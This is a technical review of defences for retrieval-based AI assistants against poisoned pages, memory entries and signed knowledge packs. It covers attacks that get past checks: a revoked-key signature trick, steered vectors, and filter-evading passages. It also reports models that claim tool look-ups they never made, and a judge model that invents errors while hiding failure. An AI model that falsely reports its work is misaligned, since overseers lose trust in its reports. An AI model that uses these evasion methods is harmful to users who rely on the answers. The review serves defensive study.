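| Check that the retrieved documents support the answer, and keep searching after the first plausible one | 28 | 69.1% |
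| Some summaries state an answer directly; check it against the underlying records and follow the records if they conflict | 67 | 19.8% |
| Do not rely on a single summary; find and cite at least two independent records before answering | 64 | 21.0% |

The general request to verify did little, probably because an agent can check its conclusion against the false summary, find that they agree and stop. The other two instructions specify which kind of document to distrust and which to prefer. The last one is worded more strictly and requires a set number of citations, but this did not improve results further.

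These better results come from a prompt written with knowledge of the attack. *DRNOISE* says this of both instructions, and therefore treats them as tests of what the model can recover, not as defences comparable to the general instruction. A company that has not yet encountered misleading summaries would have to guess that it should warn about them. An attacker who knew of the rule could plant a false delivery record instead, which the benchmark does not include. Even with a warning written for this exact problem, the agent got at least 14 fewer tasks right than it had without the summaries.

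The benchmark's mathematical model separates two ways for the agent to fail. Let r be the probability that it finds evidence against the false answer before it stops searching. The probability d that it gives the false answer is then

d = (1 − r)δ₀ + rδ₁

where δ₀ is the probability of giving the false answer without having found that evidence, and δ₁ is the probability of giving it after finding the evidence. An instruction to keep searching acts mainly on r. An instruction to prefer records to summaries can also lower δ₁.

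A sentence about continued searching could have a large effect, because small changes in an agent's chance of stopping add up over several searches. Suppose that disproving the summary takes three successful searches, and that before each one the agent has a 20% chance of stopping and giving the false answer. It will then give the false answer 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of the time. Allowing more searches won't help, since the agent has already stopped. Lowering the chance of stopping to 10% reduces the error rate to about 27%. These numbers are only illustrative, as *DRNOISE* did not measure the probabilities.

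Both failures appear in the agent's logs. On one task, it stopped after two searches, before it had found anything that ruled out the false answer. On another, the question was again which supplier had a valid certificate and three punctual deliveries. By its seventh search, the agent had records showing that Palisade Coatings met both conditions and that a Rook Machining shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The late delivery came up again in the ninth search, but the agent still answered Rook Machining. It failed to act on evidence it had retrieved, though the log doesn't establish that the model noticed the delay. The experimenters picked these logs as examples, so the logs don't indicate how common each failure is.

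### Longer instructions

If a one-sentence instruction helps, a company may be tempted to write several pages. *When Agent Governance Helps* (Johnson and Naimi, 2026) compares short and long instructions in simulated healthcare administration, where an agent reads a case, uses software tools and records a decision. The study concerns the agent's actions, not the reliability of its sources, but it is one of the few direct comparisons of this kind.

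The long version was a procedure of about 5,200 characters, covering how to set goals, check constraints and recognise decisions that belong to humans. The short one was a single sentence instructing the agent to re-read everything it wrote to the system and confirm that it had been saved. A model with 35 billion parameters averaged 0.431 over 20 tasks with neither, 0.393 with the full procedure and 0.590 with the single sentence. With the procedure cut to about 1,200 characters, it averaged 0.478. Johnson and Naimi conclude that the long text competed with the task for the model's limited capacity. With 20 tasks, the single sentence's advantage over no instruction was not statistically significant.

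Stronger models sometimes gained from the full procedure. On 25 tasks involving requests for an insurer's approval before treatment, it raised the number Claude Opus 4.8 passed from six to ten, but GPT-5.6-sol passed seven with or without it. A company therefore has to test a long prompt on the model it uses, and test it again when it changes models.

Johnson and Naimi's results also suggest looking for instructions that conflict with the warning. In some cases a tool recommended submitting a request that the case file disqualified, and one model followed the tool every time. Giving it explicit permission to override the tool changed nothing. The procedure also told the model to bring each case to its final status and never leave a decision blank. When the researchers rewrote that paragraph so that refusing, escalating or gathering more information also counted as finishing the job, the most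 persistent failures among these tasks went from a score of 0 to a full pass. The result covers very few tasks, but many assistants have a similar conflict in their prompts. For example, telling a travel assistant to doubt the pages it reads does little good if it must also always name someone to call.

Existing prompts seldom say how to treat evidence of different quality. In *Structural Quality Gaps in Practitioner AI Governance Prompts*, Zietsman (2026) collected 34 public AGENTS.md files, which software projects use to instruct AI coding agents. Three language models scored each file from 0 to 1 on five features. The weakest feature, with an average of 0.34, was what Zietsman calls data classification, which means telling the agent to handle different kinds of information differently, for example by marking inferences and keeping them apart from verified facts. The most common feature,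 at 0.70, was a required check before the agent returns its work, often in the form of software tests.

In 37% of the scorings, a file got less than half of the five available points. That share ranged from 15% with Gemini as the scorer to 50% with Claude, but all three scorers ranked data classification last. The highest-scoring file was Zietsman's own. Coding instructions may differ from the prompts of assistants that answer from documents. The study examined only what the files contain, not whether agents with fuller instructions behave better.

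### What the wording cannot supply

Suppose the travel company fills this gap and writes, "Rely only on official company sources." All ten pages are on the company's own server, so all ten seem to qualify. The model could do better if it were told that someone in purchasing had edited nine of them and a contractor the tenth, but the usual pipeline passes on a page's text without its editing history. The model therefore has to rely on each page's description of itself. An instruction to count each source only once has the same problem, because the text of a copy rarely shows what it was copied from.

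*DRNOISE* measured how much it matters how a page presents itself. The agent adopted the false claim on 54.3% of the tasks it had otherwise solved when the claim appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post, compared with 84.0% when it appeared in the trade review and 82.7% in what looked like an official audit report. So the model gave less weight to a source that looked poor. An instruction might strengthen that tendency, but whoever writes the page also decides how official it looks.

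Changing the available evidence helped GPT-5.4 about as much as the best instructions did. When the experimenters replaced one set of records with a report that stated the true answer, the model solved 63 tasks despite the false summary and without any warning. When they put all the underlying records in the prompt, so that it didn't have to search, it solved 91. The model could weigh the evidence well enough on most tasks once it was in the prompt.

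For the travel assistant, the corresponding evidence is the purchasing department's list of suppliers. The company could write, "Before you name a provider, look it up in the supplier list," and the model would probably follow the instruction most of the time. The instruction works only if the program gives the model access to the list, and a program that can do that can also look up the provider itself, every time, before the model reads the page.

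## Checking origin, integrity and date before a document is admitted

A program can run other checks even earlier, when a page enters the corpus, so that some false pages never reach the retriever. Most of these checks need little or no understanding of language. They concern who wrote a page, whether anyone has changed it, whether it is still in force and what the company has approved its source for.

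### Who may write to the corpus

The company first has to decide who can add and change travel pages. *Signed but Steerable* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) describes such a rule for knowledge packs, signed bundles of documents that a publisher sends to devices without an internet connection. One contributor's key is enough to add a passage, but replacing or deleting a passage requires several editors' signatures. Under this rule, a contractor couldn't alter the nine pages about the Corporate Travel Portal but could still add a tenth about ABC Travel Support. The company would have to restrict additions too, at least on subjects such as suppliers.

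An assistant's memory is harder to protect because the assistant writes to it. Outsiders don't need write permission if they can get the assistant to save a note for them, and most major assistants accept the kind of prefilled link that Microsoft found in emails. In *SMSR* (2026), a server tags every memory entry it saves with a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and later ignores entries without a valid tag. This blocks records inserted directly into the database. On its own, it would not block a note that the assistant saved after reading a false web page, because the server would give that note a valid tag too.

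### Signatures and content credentials

Keyed hashes suit a single organisation, because anyone who can check one can also create one. For documents from outside, a digital signature is better, because the publisher's public key can be used to check a signature but not to create one.

C2PA's content credential is a signed record of a file's history. It contains statements about the file, such as who created or edited it, and a hash that ties the record to that file. A certificate links the signing key to a named signer, and the checking software looks for that signer on a trust list (C2PA, 2025). A timestamp from a third party can show that the record existed before the certificate expired. However, the format lets a signer exclude some parts of a file from the tamper check (*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, 2026).

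C2PA's format is best known for images and video, but it also covers text. According to PyPI's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, a web page can carry its credential in the HTML, and a structured file can carry it in a comment. For plain text, Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, describe a scheme that converts the credential into invisible characters. These characters survive copying and pasting, but according to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the specification reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible.

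A retrieval pipeline can easily destroy such a credential, because it strips the HTML from a page and cuts the text into passages. The company should therefore check the credential on the complete original and store the result with each passage. A missing credential proves little, since publishers choose whether to use credentials and most upload routes remove them, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. A valid credential also doesn't show that a person wrote the text, because, as *On-Device Watermarking* (2025) points out, a genuine author can sign something a model generated.

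Signature checks also miss much of what can be wrong with a corpus. In an earlier study, *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026), Feretzakis and Papaspyridis gave a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer, nine bad updates to its knowledge pack. A check of signatures and hashes rejected three. It accepted the other six, including an old pack, an expired one and one signed with a key the publisher had revoked. A fuller check, which also covered version numbers, expiry dates and revoked keys, rejected all nine. Both checks took about 4.5 milliseconds.

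At first, the fuller check accepted a signature from any key it had ever trusted, then looked up whether the key named in the pack had been revoked. An attacker could get past it by signing with a revoked key and naming the current one. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake in review and repeated the tests.

The signature covers both a passage and its vector, but it does not show that the two match. A vector is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage or question, and the retriever compares vectors to search quickly. Publishers often ship the vectors with the text because small devices compute them slowly. An attacker inside the publisher could pair a harmless passage with a vector that makes the retriever return it for unrelated questions.

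The device could recompute each vector and compare, but results differ slightly between machines, so it has to accept some deviation. Let α be the largest angle of deviation it accepts, and let m be the angle by which the right passage beats its closest competitor on a given question. By moving the competitor's vector, an attacker can put it first when

m < α

*Signed but Steerable* reports that a tolerance of 2.6 degrees left 25% of questions exposed with one embedding model and 17% with another, among questions for which the right passage had ranked first. With a tolerance of 25 degrees, which allowed for rounding in a compressed model, an attack on the Raspberry Pi cut correct answers from 75% to 39%. A company can avoid this problem by computing its own vectors from the approved text.

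### Versions, expiry and replacement

A version number lets a system refuse an older document, but it doesn't help the system detect that someone is withholding a newer one. An expiry date limits how long the old one can be used, provided the system's clock is right. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) proposes an expiry field for every memory entry, so that old notes eventually disappear. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes designs that also record each entry's source and version when the system writes it, which makes it possible to undo a bad change.

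These records help only if the retriever uses them. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems an old policy and the one that replaced it, then asked an ordinary question. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbade this. Two of the systems returned both policies and always ranked the old one higher. Agents using these two systems took the forbidden action in more than 40% of trials.

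The agents could not tell which policy was in force because they received only the text of each record, while the "revoked" label stayed in the database. Other systems either never recorded the revocation or hid the label from the application. By default, mem0 withheld expired records, and it returned them only when the researchers overrode that setting.

A signature check would not have caught the old policy, because it was the organisation's own. Shen and colleagues built a guard that removes revoked records each time the agent reads from memory. It works when the revocation label is visible or the returned records openly conflict. For the travel assistant, this means filtering out replaced pages at every retrieval as well as at admission.

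### Approved uses

An authentic, current page may still come from someone with no authority over the claim. A company might accept the travel team as a source on cancellation procedures but accept supplier names only from the purchasing team. A program can enforce such a rule if each page is labeled with its source and subject.

Labels are easy to lose in an assistant's memory. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes an agent that summarises an untrusted web page in its own words, so the note looks like the agent's own. The paper proposes keeping the original source attached to everything derived from it. *MemLineage* (2026) similarly records which entries each note came from, and refuses a sensitive action if the justification for it traces back to outside material. These rules would protect the employee at the airport only if the company counted naming a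 provider as a sensitive action. Faizan would also give vendors and emergency contacts extra scrutiny, and hold a conflicting note until the user confirms it.

### Checking a memory against its source

A system can also compare a note with the text it came from before saving it, though this takes a language model. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, published such a method in July. It works as follows:

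1. The model extracts a possible fact from a conversation or document.
2. The program asks the model how strongly the source supports that fact, from 0 (contradicted) to 1 (fully supported).
3. It asks five times and averages the scores.
4. It saves the fact if the average is at least 0.7, and otherwise discards it.

Zhang and Li tested the method on sets in which half the candidate facts were false. With Qwen2.5-32B as the model, the results were:

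| Test set | False facts among those saved | Correct facts saved |
|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | 1.2% | 100% |
| Long conversations | 34.1% | 58% |
| Conversations about personal details | 36.7% | 93% |

On the synthetic texts, the F1 score (a measure of overlap with the right answer) for answers based on the memory rose from 0.474 to 0.840. Zhang and Li treat this as a best case, because the texts were short and unambiguous. On the two sets of real conversations the score hardly changed, but the researchers had already put the correct facts into memory, so that result is not very informative.

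The conversation results are weaker than the percentages may suggest. In the set about personal details, the reported rates correspond to saving 38 of the 41 correct facts and 22 of the 41 false ones, even though the memory already contained the correct versions of the false facts. Results also depend on the model. On the long conversations, Llama-3.3-70B reduced the false share to 19.0% and saved 68% of the correct facts.

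Asking a model repeatedly adds little. On the synthetic texts, asking ten questions instead of one raised the share of saved facts that were correct by at most two percentage points. Five replies from one model about one text are likely to repeat the same mistake.

A perfect score would show only that the note matches its source. If the assistant correctly copies "ABC Travel Support is the official provider" from the tenth page, the page fully supports the note, and all five replies should reflect that. The supplier list is a stronger test because purchasing maintains it independently of whoever wrote the page. Zhang and Li call consistency a proxy for correctness and warn that users may mistake the filtered memory for verified fact.

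### Receipts for tool calls

If the assistant is supposed to consult the supplier list, the company also needs to know that it did, because models sometimes report look-ups they never made. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, March 2026) proposes a signed receipt for each look-up. When the model requests a look-up, the surrounding program carries it out and creates a receipt containing the tool's name, the time, hashes of the request and the result, and details such as the number of results. The program signs the receipt with a key that the model can't access.

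The model then cites a receipt for each claim in its answer, and the program checks the claim against the receipt. A claim fails if the receipt doesn't exist, or if the model reports five results where the receipt records three. Basu writes that the signature protects the number of results, but the published formula leaves out both that number and the extracted facts, which needs fixing before anyone builds this.

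In a test on 1,200 responses with planted errors, receipts exposed 91% of the errors, while asking the model twice and flagging any differences exposed 45%. Receipts also raised fewer false alarms on 600 clean responses, 4% against 12%. The 91% may be slightly too high, because the six types of error were equally common and their separate rates average about 87%. The test also favours receipts, since most of the planted errors misreported what a tool had done or returned. Still, it shows that an outside record can catch many errors that asking the model twice misses.

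A receipt proves that a call took place and what it returned, but the returned data can still be wrong. If the assistant searches the travel pages and finds the tenth one, it gets a valid receipt for the wrong supplier. Basu found that 1.3% of the claims marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned incorrect data.

### Which false pages get through

Whether these checks stop the page about ABC Travel Support depends on how it got there.

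| Origin of the false page or note | Check that stops it |
|---|---|
| An outsider tries to upload it | Write permissions |
| Someone alters a genuine page after approval | Hash or signature |
| The contract with ABC Travel Support has ended | Expiry date or version record, if someone entered the change |
| A contractor with write access adds it | Approved uses, if only purchasing may name suppliers |
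| The assistant saves the claim from a web page | Approved uses, if the note keeps its web label |
| An authorised purchasing employee types the wrong supplier | None |
| An attacker signs it with a purchasing employee's key | None, until the company revokes the key |

The page with the typing mistake is authentic, current and from an approved author, but it is still wrong. The attacker's page is a forgery, but it passes the same checks because its signature is valid. In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis took 30 questions that a small model had answered correctly, wrote five false passages for each and released them in a validly signed pack. The pack passed every check, and the model then answered none of the 30 correctly. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined 15 and gave another answer to one. Later checks on whether the passages were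 relevant and supported the answer caught only one of the 14, because the false passages were relevant and did support the planted answers. The researchers conclude that publishers have to establish trust in the content before they sign it.

### The cost of strict admission

A company could respond by admitting only documents from a few established sources, but that would exclude true information too. A small airport's website may be the first to announce a closure, yet have no content credential and no record with the company. A rule against contradictions could block a true notice that the portal's phone number has changed, because it would contradict the nine older pages. In *Signed but Steerable*, a screen for contradictions quarantined a harmless addition. ConsistencyGate rejected 42% of the correct facts in the long conversations, and in real use the assistant would lose those facts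 permanently.

Instead of rejecting a conflicting notice, the company could hold it for a person to review, or admit the source for limited purposes. The assistant could then tell the employee that the airport's website reports a closure, while still taking every phone number from the supplier list.

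## Checking what a document claims

A page can pass every check of origin, integrity and date and still name the wrong supplier, so the company also has to test the claim itself. Any such test compares the claim with something else, and a false claim passes if it matches what it is compared with.

| Check | What it compares the claim with | False claims it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | Another text, such as a retrieved page | Those the other text repeats |
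| Language model as judge | The texts in its prompt and its training | Those the texts support and its training did not cover |
| Fresh search | Pages from a different corpus | Those that have spread to that corpus, or that it says nothing about |
| Curated database | A maintained record | Those the record repeats or does not cover |
| Signals inside the answering model | The other texts in the prompt | Those that fit the other texts |

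The database is the best choice where it applies, but the purchasing department's list covers only suppliers. Most claims on a travel page, such as how to rebook a flight or who approves a hotel, are not in any database, so the company needs one of the other checks for them.

### A trust score based on entailment

Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy RAG*, built a checking program around an entailment model, which estimates the probability of each possible result of an entailment check. The program gives the retrieved documents and the answer a joint score between 0 and 1, called the trust index:

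T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

- F, for factuality, measures how strongly the retrieved documents support the answer. The entailment model compares the answer with each document, and the program combines the support it finds. If no document clearly supports the answer, F is 0.5.
- C, for consistency, estimates how well the documents agree with one another. Giri and colleagues give no formula for it.
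- P is the estimated probability of poisoning. For each document, the program looks for phrases typical of hidden instructions, odd formatting, a contradiction between the document's two halves, contradictions with other documents, and a meaning unusually far from the rest. It then averages the results, giving more weight to the documents closest to the question.

F therefore doesn't measure whether the answer is true. It also leaves out contradictions, because the entailment model gave both unrelated and contradictory texts a contradiction probability of about 0.99.

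The program flags the case if T is below 0.5. Because P can otherwise lower T by at most 0.25, Giri and colleagues added a correction for cases where P is above 0.70. The program then multiplies T by 1 − 0.4(P − 0.70)/0.30, a factor that falls to 0.6 when P reaches 1.

Suppose the travel assistant retrieves five pages that correctly name the portal, and answers accordingly. With illustrative values of 0.9 for F and C and 0.1 for P,

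T = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.90

Now suppose all five pages name ABC Travel Support in equally fluent prose. The answer still matches the pages and the pages still match one another, so F and C don't change. For P, take 0.32, the average that Giri and colleagues measured when they had replaced a name or number in a document. Then

T = 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.845

The false answer passes because, with F and C this high, the program would flag it only if P exceeded about 0.91. The true notice of the portal's new phone number could score lower than the false pages. If its conflict with the older pages lowered C to 0.3 and raised P to 0.4, T would be 0.615.

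Giri and colleagues tested the program with 50 questions about common misconceptions. Llama 3.3 70B answered the questions first from a clean corpus and then from one in which the researchers had altered 30% of the documents, so about 15 in every 100 cases were poisoned.

| Alteration | Poisoned cases caught | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction | 100% | 99% |
| Added contradicting statement | 53.3% | 92% |
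| Misleading qualifiers | 20% | 88% |
| Replaced name or number | 0% | 85% |
| Random mix of these | 40% | 91% |

The accuracy figures are less impressive than they look, because a program that trusted everything would score 85%. On the mix of clean and poisoned cases, the trust index caught 6 of the 15 poisoned ones and raised no false alarms. With so few cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 20% to 64%. The test may understate the program's ability, because a poisoned document counted as missed even if the retriever never returned it.

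Entailment alone caught none of the 15 cases, which is expected when the model copies its answer from a false document. The poison detector alone caught eight and raised two false alarms, so adding the other two terms made the program more cautious but less sensitive.

The score also depends on how the answering model writes. Qwen 3.5 35B tended to hedge its answers, which lowered F even when the answers were correct, and accuracy fell to 71%. The best threshold ranged from 0.43 for Qwen to 0.71 for Llama. On FEVER, a set of claims based on Wikipedia, accuracy was 73%, again worse than trusting everything.

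Another test used 40 rules for writing secure software. The program caught 58% of the cases with a replaced name or value, apparently because the change conflicted with related rules, but most of its alarms were false. It caught no misleading qualifiers. Giri and colleagues conclude that detecting such edits requires outside knowledge, for example from the public database Wikidata. They measured only detection, not whether the answering model would have repeated the false claims.

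### A language model as judge

A language model can also compare texts, and it can draw on its training as well, as the auditing model in Yu and colleagues' system does. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) measured how well a model can judge claims from its training alone. They took true claims from FEVER, made false versions by changing a number or a name, and showed both versions to three small models from different developers.

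By majority vote, the judges accepted 42.7% of the claims with a false number and 11.9% of those with a false name. They also rejected about 40% of the true claims. When Zhou and Lin added the evidence from Wikipedia, the same judges made no mistakes.

This is a best case, because each false claim was a small edit that the evidence directly contradicted. On scientific claims, Zhou and Lin tried a weaker source, a simple keyword search that supplied one sentence for each claim the judges had accepted from memory. Even this source reduced the share of false claims accepted from 21.1% to 1.6%, but it also reduced the share of true claims accepted by about half, from 59.5% to 29.5%.

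References made the judges more likely to accept claims that contradicted themselves. They accepted 1.3% of these claims when judging from memory and 13.8% when given a reference, perhaps because they focused on whether the claim matched the reference.

A company with thousands of pages may want to give a judge many of them at once. In *When Auditors Fabricate*, Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues (2026) planted three errors in each of 150 academic papers: a misspelling, a reversed claim (such as "robust" changed to "fragile") and an absurd phrase, often "dolphin choir". They asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find the errors in 60 of the papers.

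| Papers per batch | Batches | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| 3 or 7 | 2 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
| 8 | 6 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

Batch size is a doubtful explanation for this result, although Parekh and colleagues describe it as a collapse at large scale. Gemini found 15 of 21 errors in the batch of seven papers, and the batches that failed had only one more paper. Gemini also had to fetch every paper from a web address and may not have loaded them all, a problem Parekh and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran each test only once.

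How Gemini failed matters more for a verification layer. It never reported that anything had gone wrong. It returned complete tables of errors, with page numbers and explanations, including a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster" that appear in none of the papers. Parekh and colleagues give seven examples of these inventions in the large batches but no overall rate. When Gemini checked papers one at a time, all six errors it reported in one paper were ones that nobody had planted, although some may have been real mistakes in the original.

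An ordinary program can catch these invented phrases by searching the paper for each phrase the judge reports, but it can't find errors that the judge missed. In the smaller batches, Gemini found 9 of 12 absurd phrases but only 6 of 12 reversed claims, and an incorrect supplier name is more like a reversed claim than an absurd phrase.

### Memory, a curated collection and a fresh search

The company could also search for the claim elsewhere, such as on the open web, and then decide which source to believe. *CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) tested a system that does this for medical questions. One model answers each question from memory, then with passages from a fixed medical collection, and then with the results of a new web search. The same model then compares the three answers, their evidence and a rating of each web source.

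If the web answer disagrees with the other two, the system can accept it only if the evidence addresses the disagreement directly, comes from a credible source, explicitly supports the web answer and explains why the agreed answer is less suitable. The system also checks whether the agreed answer might be out of date. If the conflict remains, it searches again for the disputed point.

With o3-mini as the model, the percentages of correct answers were:

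| Evidence | MedQA (licensing exam) | PubMedQA (research abstracts) | NEJM-QA (specialist exams) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 92.4 | 79.4 | 84.1 | 87.5 |
| Fixed collection | 92.1 | 82.0 | 80.8 | 87.0 |
| Web search | 87.8 | 77.8 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| All three, weighed | 92.7 | 81.6 | 85.0 | 88.3 |

Relying on the web alone lowered scores by more than four points compared with memory, while weighing all three sources raised them by less than one. In a test with the smaller Qwen-3.5-9B, the system triggered 123 further searches, and only 12 of them changed the answer.

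Qwen gained much more overall, rising from 72.2% to 80.0% on MedQA and from 66.6% to 73.7% on NEJM-QA. It had more room to benefit from outside sources, but GPT-4o's search tool supplied the web evidence, so part of the gain may have come from a stronger model selecting the material.

On a set of patient cases, o3-mini's score rose from 71.3 to 82.4. However, the search found the published report behind the case for 60% of the diagnosis questions and 75% of the treatment questions, so the gain may come more from finding that report than from weighing conflicting sources. On open-ended health conversations, the full system lowered o3-mini's score from 0.333 to 0.242. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra evidence interfered with answers that were already good.

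None of these tests involved planted documents. The method also needs sources with information about the question. For the travel question, the model's memory would not help, and a web search for ABC Travel Support might mainly return the firm's own website.

### Signals inside the answering model

A detector program can inspect the internal numbers that the answering model produces as it processes the pages, at least if the model is open. Researchers often report a detector's performance as an AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A detector that guesses has an AUC of 0.5.

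Noël (2025), in *Catching Contamination Before Generation*, gave small models a few facts followed by a statement that fitted or contradicted them. Noël treated the words as a network linked by attention and measured how sharply the model's internal numbers varied between linked words. In Llama-3.2-1B, this measure separated the two kinds of statement almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 1.0. Without the facts, its AUC for telling true statements from false ones was 0.497, which is about chance. The measure therefore tests whether a statement is consistent with the prompt. The experiment used only 118 statements, all written to fixed patterns.

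A false document can make a model more certain, so the company can't rely on flagging hesitant answers. In *When Context Bites*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2026) replaced two of five retrieved documents with planted ones, and Llama-3.1-8B gave its answers with higher confidence and varied them less from run to run. Its attention was also concentrated on the planted documents. A simple classifier using that pattern had an AUC of 0.83 to 0.93 on three sets of questions. Four language models asked to spot the poisoning ranged from 0.53 to 0.85, and the larger ones did not do better.

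*Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that removes suspicious passages based on how much attention the model gives each one while writing its answer. If the attention is very unevenly shared, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and checks again. For closed models such as GPT-4o, it uses the attention of an open model. With one poisoned passage in ten, attacks succeeded on average about 26% of the time without the filter and 7% with one version of it, across 30 combinations of model, question set and attack. Attackers who optimised a passage to avoid uneven attention succeeded up to 35% of the time, but they needed detailed access to the system and up to 10,000 seconds of computing per question.

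Heavy attention shows that a passage influenced the answer, whether or not the passage is true. Choudhary and colleagues note that if very few passages contain the right answer, the filter may remove them. It could remove the notice with the portal's new phone number, for example. If all ten pages named ABC Travel Support, attention might be spread quite evenly across them, and the filter would have little to act on. Choudhary and colleagues also write that no such method can settle a conflict between one true and one false passage without outside evidence.

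### A second model as the checker

A judge from another developer may not offer independent evidence, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models from one leaderboard on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models made the same errors more often when they shared a company or architecture. More accurate models also did so, even when they came from different companies.

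Newer models show the same tendency. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They used a file-compression program to measure how much structure each pair of models shared in their free-form texts, then compared this with how often the pair gave the same wrong answers. Agreement on wrong answers above chance was 0.167 (out of a maximum of 1) for the pairs with the most similar texts and 0.086 for those with the least similar. Choosing unlike models roughly halved the shared errors but did not eliminate them.

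*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Shared errors also occur outside multiple-choice tests. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

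Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converted such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they are worth

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

In Kohli's study, nine judges from seven model families had a correlation of 0.391 on an entailment task. This makes them worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more judges with the same correlation would never raise that to 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the shared errors may have been defensible readings, because the study used sentences on which human annotators often disagreed and treated the majority's reading as correct.

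A company can use this formula to estimate what it loses by using one model family throughout. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product descriptions in online shops, found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. Two judges would count as about 1.3 independent votes if they came from the same family and about 1.5 if they came from different families, a gain of only about a fifth of a vote.

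It also matters how closely the judge is related to the model that wrote the answer. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that models improved results more by checking answers from other families than by checking their own or those of close relatives. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) likewise found that judges from all four families it tested favoured their own family's outputs. If the travel assistant and its judge belong to the same family, the judge may approve the assistant's mistakes too readily. *CLEAR* suggests that changing the judge is not always enough, though. Using a second model to assess the web evidence raised Qwen's MedQA score from 80.0% to 83.6% but lowered o3-mini's from 92.7% to 92.1%.

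A good reference made a larger difference in Zhou and Lin's experiments. They also tested three bigger judges, each from a different developer, on 190 false scientific claims. Without a reference, a majority of the judges accepted 44 claims, including 21 that all three accepted. When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges the published abstract for each of those 44 claims, the number accepted fell to 2.

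## Counting independent sources instead of documents

Documents that repeat the same mistake should count as fewer votes than their number, just as judges that make the same mistakes should. Suppose nine travel pages name the Corporate Travel Portal and a tenth names ABC Travel Support. If one employee wrote the first of the nine and colleagues pasted its contact line into the other eight, all nine would name the portal even if that employee had been wrong, so they are weaker evidence against the tenth page than nine independently written pages would be.

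Agreement counts as evidence because people who find something out separately seldom arrive at the same mistake. A copy agrees with its original whether the original is right or wrong. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, puts this in terms of mutual information. Let Θ be the unknown fact, R the reports already received and Z a new one. The new report adds nothing if

I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

which means that anyone who has R learns no more about Θ from Z. The report may have a different author, wording and argument and still meet this condition.

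### Reading separately, combining by formula

When a program puts all ten pages into one prompt, the model has to interpret each page and also decide how much ten pages are worth together. Wu (2026), in *Split the Labor*, proposes separating these jobs, because interpretation needs context and judgement while combination needs fixed arithmetic and the option of returning no answer. In this design a model reads each source by itself and fills in a record with four fields:

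- the hypothesis, such as "ABC Travel Support is the official provider"
- a reliability grade
- the rationale for the reading
- the provenance of the source

A formula then combines the records. The program computes the grade from things it can observe, such as the length of the source and whether the model gave a reason grounded in the text. It does not use the model's stated confidence, which is often a poor guide to accuracy.

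The formula is Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability of the claim before anyone reads a source, α the probability that a source asserts the claim if it is true, and β the probability that a source asserts it if it is false. Each source that asserts the claim multiplies the odds by α/β. Each source that could have asserted it and did not multiplies them by (1 − α)/(1 − β). If k of n sources assert the claim, and they err independently, then

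odds = π/(1 − π) × (α/β)ᵏ × ((1 − α)/(1 − β))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Wu writes this with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum with one term per source:

log-odds = log(π/(1 − π)) + k log(α/β) + (n − k) log((1 − α)/(1 − β))

With α = 0.9, β = 0.2 and π = 0.2, the odds start at 0.25. Each assertion multiplies them by 4.5 and each silence by 0.125. The first two rows below are Wu's example, and the others apply the same values to different cases.

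| Case | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Two of three sources assert the claim | 0.25 × 4.5² × 0.125 = 0.63 | 0.39 |
| Two of six sources assert it | 0.25 × 4.5² × 0.125⁴ = 0.0012 | 0.001 |
| Two assert it, and the others' silence means nothing | 0.25 × 4.5² = 5.1 | 0.84 |
| Five assert it independently | 0.25 × 4.5⁵ = 461 | 0.998 |
| Five assert it, but four copied the first | 0.25 × 4.5 = 1.1 | 0.53 |

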